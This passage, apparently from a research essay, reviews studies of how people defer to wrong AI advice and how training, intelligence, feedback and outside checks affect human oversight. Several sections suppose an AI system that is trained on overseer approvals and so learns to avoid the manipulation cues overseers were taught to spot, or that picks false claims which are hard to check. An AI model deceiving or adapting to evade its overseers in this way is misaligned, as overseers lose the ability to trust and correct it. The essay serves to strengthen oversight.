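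A different approach worked better in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). In one experiment, 450 people solved seven problems adapted from the CRT and could consult an AI assistant on six of them. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong answer on others. About half of the people earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

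| Study | Group | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Control | 44% | 19% | 0.73 |
| | Lesson about AI | 51% | 37% | 0.37 |
| Shaw and Nave | Control | 20% | 12% | 0.31 |
| | Payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.22 |

*The d′ values are calculated from the group averages. The figures for Shaw and Nave cover only problems on which people consulted the assistant.*

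Payment and feedback made people reject wrong advice more often and correct advice less often, which is a sign of better judgment. We can't tell from the experiment how much of this came from the money and how much from the feedback. People who had both also solved more problems without the assistant (64 percent versus 42 percent), so they may simply have worked harder. Even with both, they accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

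A warning or short lesson can apparently help people use AI advice, but we can't assume that it will. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI system's biases. Puppart and Aru cite earlier work in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error, accepting wrong advice and ignoring good advice. But TRR 318, a research center at Paderborn University, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which urging people to be skeptical did not help them use fallible AI advice and tended to make them worse at it.

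### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

An overseer who doesn't know whether an answer is right can look for evidence. Recchia and colleagues tested how well this works with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each freelancer answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

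People first gave the probability that each answer was correct. They then read the answer and reasoning of an early version of GPT-4, revised their probabilities, did about 20 minutes of online research, and gave a final judgment. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75 percent of the questions.

After doing research, people were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong. They ended up right 73 to 74 percent of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every answer without research. They were somewhat sensitive to errors, since their confidence rose less when the model's answer was wrong than when it was correct.

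Their explanations suggest what went wrong. Many treated finding nothing against the model's answer as support for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would have found any contradiction that existed, and a person with no legal training may not find one in 20 minutes.

Half the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. These people did no better overall. They became less willing to accept the model's correct answers but were just as willing to accept its wrong ones. Experts thought that only 39 percent of the research questions for problems the model had got wrong were likely to point a non-expert toward the truth.

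The model in this experiment wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A manipulative system could make the problem worse by choosing false claims that are hard to look up, or by suggesting searches that support them. Newer models also make fewer mistakes on such questions. Deferring to them is therefore usually a better strategy than it was here, but overseers get less practice at noticing the mistakes that remain. An expert judge, however, might have found contradictions that these freelancers missed.

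### Do experts and intelligent people miss fewer errors?

Expertise doesn't help much if people don't use it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review an exercise already graded 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair grade, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

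When the grade of 5 was too low, the teachers' own grades were 22 percent further from the fair grade if they thought an AI system had given the 5, a difference of about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale. When the 5 was too high, labeling it as an AI grade made no clear difference. The teachers seem to have treated a harsh AI grade as a sign of competence.

The effect was clear among teachers with postgraduate degrees and among those confident with technology, but not among the others. The estimates are too uncertain to show that these groups differ, but the results give no sign that more education protects people from deferring to AI. Physicians seem susceptible too. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute report two experiments in which physicians had trouble learning from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions.

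Attitudes to AI may matter more than a person's background. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures and included deliberate errors. At least a week earlier, they had surveyed 1,230 of these people about AI.

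Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than demographic traits such as age and sex. People who were skeptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong, so doubting the AI helped. If only 20 figures in 1,000 were wrong, the skeptics' extra rejections of correct figures could easily outnumber the extra errors they caught.

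The kind of error also made a large difference. People caught 82 percent of the errors in which the AI had garbled a number, but only 31 percent of those they could catch only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. A manager might notice that a recommendation gives the wrong number of nurses on duty but miss that it counts trainees as fully qualified. More intelligent people might catch more errors of the second kind, but Beck and colleagues did not measure intelligence.

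Shaw and Nave measured fluid intelligence with a two-minute test. In their first experiment, 359 people solved the CRT problems with or without the AI assistant. Those without it got 46 percent right. Those with it got 71 percent right when it was set to be correct and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. People with higher fluid intelligence followed its wrong advice less often. In the second experiment, with 485 people, fluid intelligence made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice.

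Across the researchers' combined data from 1,372 people, more intelligent people's accuracy depended somewhat less on whether the assistant was right. Trust in AI increased this dependence, and its effect per standard deviation was almost three times as strong as that of intelligence. A hospital that chose its overseers by intelligence alone could therefore end up with very intelligent people who trust the system too much.

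These problems are also easier to check than most of an overseer's work. Someone who can solve a puzzle knows when the assistant's answer is wrong. We can't infer from this how intelligence would help an overseer judge an argument about surgery or computer security that they couldn't have produced.

### Training against a system that adapts

The case for training overseers is mostly practical. A course costs little, takes minutes or hours, and is open to people already in the job. Trainers can also revise it when they discover a new way that AI systems mislead people.

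The lessons would probably need different examples from those in the games and videos. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience AI failures themselves, not just read about them. A course for the manager could include a recommendation that cites only the favorable trials, or one with a hidden assumption in the middle of a long calculation. These would be closer to the manager's work than a social media post meant to cause outrage.

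An AI system can stop using the techniques that overseers learn to spot. Suppose some of its misleading recommendations warn of disaster and others calmly present selected figures, and managers approve half of each kind. After a course on emotional manipulation, they approve only 20 percent of the alarming ones but still half of the calm ones. If the developers keep training the system on these approvals, it will produce fewer alarming recommendations and more calm ones. The managers may then conclude that the system has become more honest, because they see less of what they learned to look for.

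This would still be a gain if the calm recommendations were less persuasive, but the results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest they wouldn't be. Their models persuaded people most when prompted to provide facts and evidence. Developers could slow the adaptation by keeping some trained overseers' verdicts out of the system's training, but that wouldn't help if the system had already learned about the course from published material.

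Training might also protect people against manipulation it doesn't cover. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation made people resist new arguments as well. But those arguments were against a belief that the training had defended. An overseer has no fixed belief to defend and has to accept the system's claims when they are true.

### Extrapolating beyond the human range

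A system can't get around an overseer's intelligence just by changing its tone. An overseer who can follow the system's reasoning may find a wrong step in it, even if the system used a technique that no course has covered. Intelligence also helps an overseer catch honest mistakes, which are probably far more common than manipulation. The risk, as McGuire described, is that people who can follow a technical argument are also the ones it can persuade.

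Some people hope that future technology will raise human intelligence well above its present range. It is tempting to estimate how well such enhanced people would do by extending the existing results. In the headline experiments, the average d′ was 1.19, and each standard deviation of CRT score went with about 0.33 more. If that continued indefinitely, someone five standard deviations above average would have a d′ of

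1.19 + 5 × 0.33 = 2.84

That is roughly what an overseer would need for half of the flags to be correct. But on a bell curve, only about one person in 3.5 million is that far above average. None of the experiments measured such people, and the CRT is too short to distinguish them from anyone else who answers every question correctly.

The true relationship could be weaker or stronger than a straight line would suggest. It would be weaker if judgment depends mainly on facts that people can't work out by reasoning, such as what happened in a trial at twelve hospitals. It would be stronger if only people above a certain level of ability can check every step of an argument and everyone else has to take it on trust. We can't tell which is the case from the relationship between CRT scores and headline ratings. Because that relationship is a correlation, it also can't show that raising someone's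 intelligence would improve their judgment.

AI systems are improving too, and developers could make them more convincing to enhanced overseers by training them on those overseers' approval. A false headline, by contrast, stays the same however intelligent its readers become. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which AI advisers argued for answers that were right only half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so their accuracy fell as the advisers improved. More intelligent overseers would help most if their ability grew at least as fast as the system's ability to persuade them.

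For the same reason, results with today's overseers may not hold for far more capable systems. A person who catches most errors in a system's current work may catch few in work they can't follow, and a higher test score or a better course wouldn't necessarily reveal this in advance.

### Using both, with feedback and outside checks

Since training doesn't seem to help people with high cognitive ability much more or less than others, a hospital could choose managers who reason well and then train them. The managers would also need to find out when they were wrong, which would rarely happen in ordinary work because a recommendation that successfully manipulates them looks like a good one.

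The hospital could solve part of this problem by adding recommendations with known flaws to the managers' work and promptly telling them which ones they missed. It should also tell them which honest recommendations they wrongly rejected, or the exercise might only make them more suspicious. The feedback exercises for Bad News followed the same principle and mainly helped players recognize real news.

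*FindTheFlaws* provides material for this kind of practice. It contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts have marked or described errors in many of the flawed ones. Trainers could use it to check whether overseers find the actual error or reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. But planted flaws may be easier to spot than errors from an AI system that has learned what its overseers overlook, so good scores could be falsely reassuring.

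Overseers can also get help from a second AI system, as in debate. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate on questions that the model had got wrong. Overall, though, participants were no more accurate than the model alone. Relying on AI to check answers could also weaken the overseer's own skills. Drawing on a study of misinformation detection, the MIT Media Lab cautions that tools which mainly give quick answers may improve people's performance at the time but somewhat reduce their own ability.

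A second human judge would reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose two judges like the discriminating one each review all 1,000 recommendations separately, and the hospital investigates only those that both flag. If their errors are unrelated, they will both flag about 11 manipulative recommendations and 61 honest ones. About 16 percent of these shared flags will be correct, up from 5.8 percent for one judge, but the pair will catch about four fewer manipulative recommendations. But two managers who took the same course and trust the same system will often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

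Some checks don't depend on how convincing a recommendation is. If the system predicts that a new timetable will cut cancelled operations by a tenth, the hospital can try it in two departments and count the cancellations. Even if the system had learned to win the manager's approval, that wouldn't help it pass this test, as long as it had no influence over the count.
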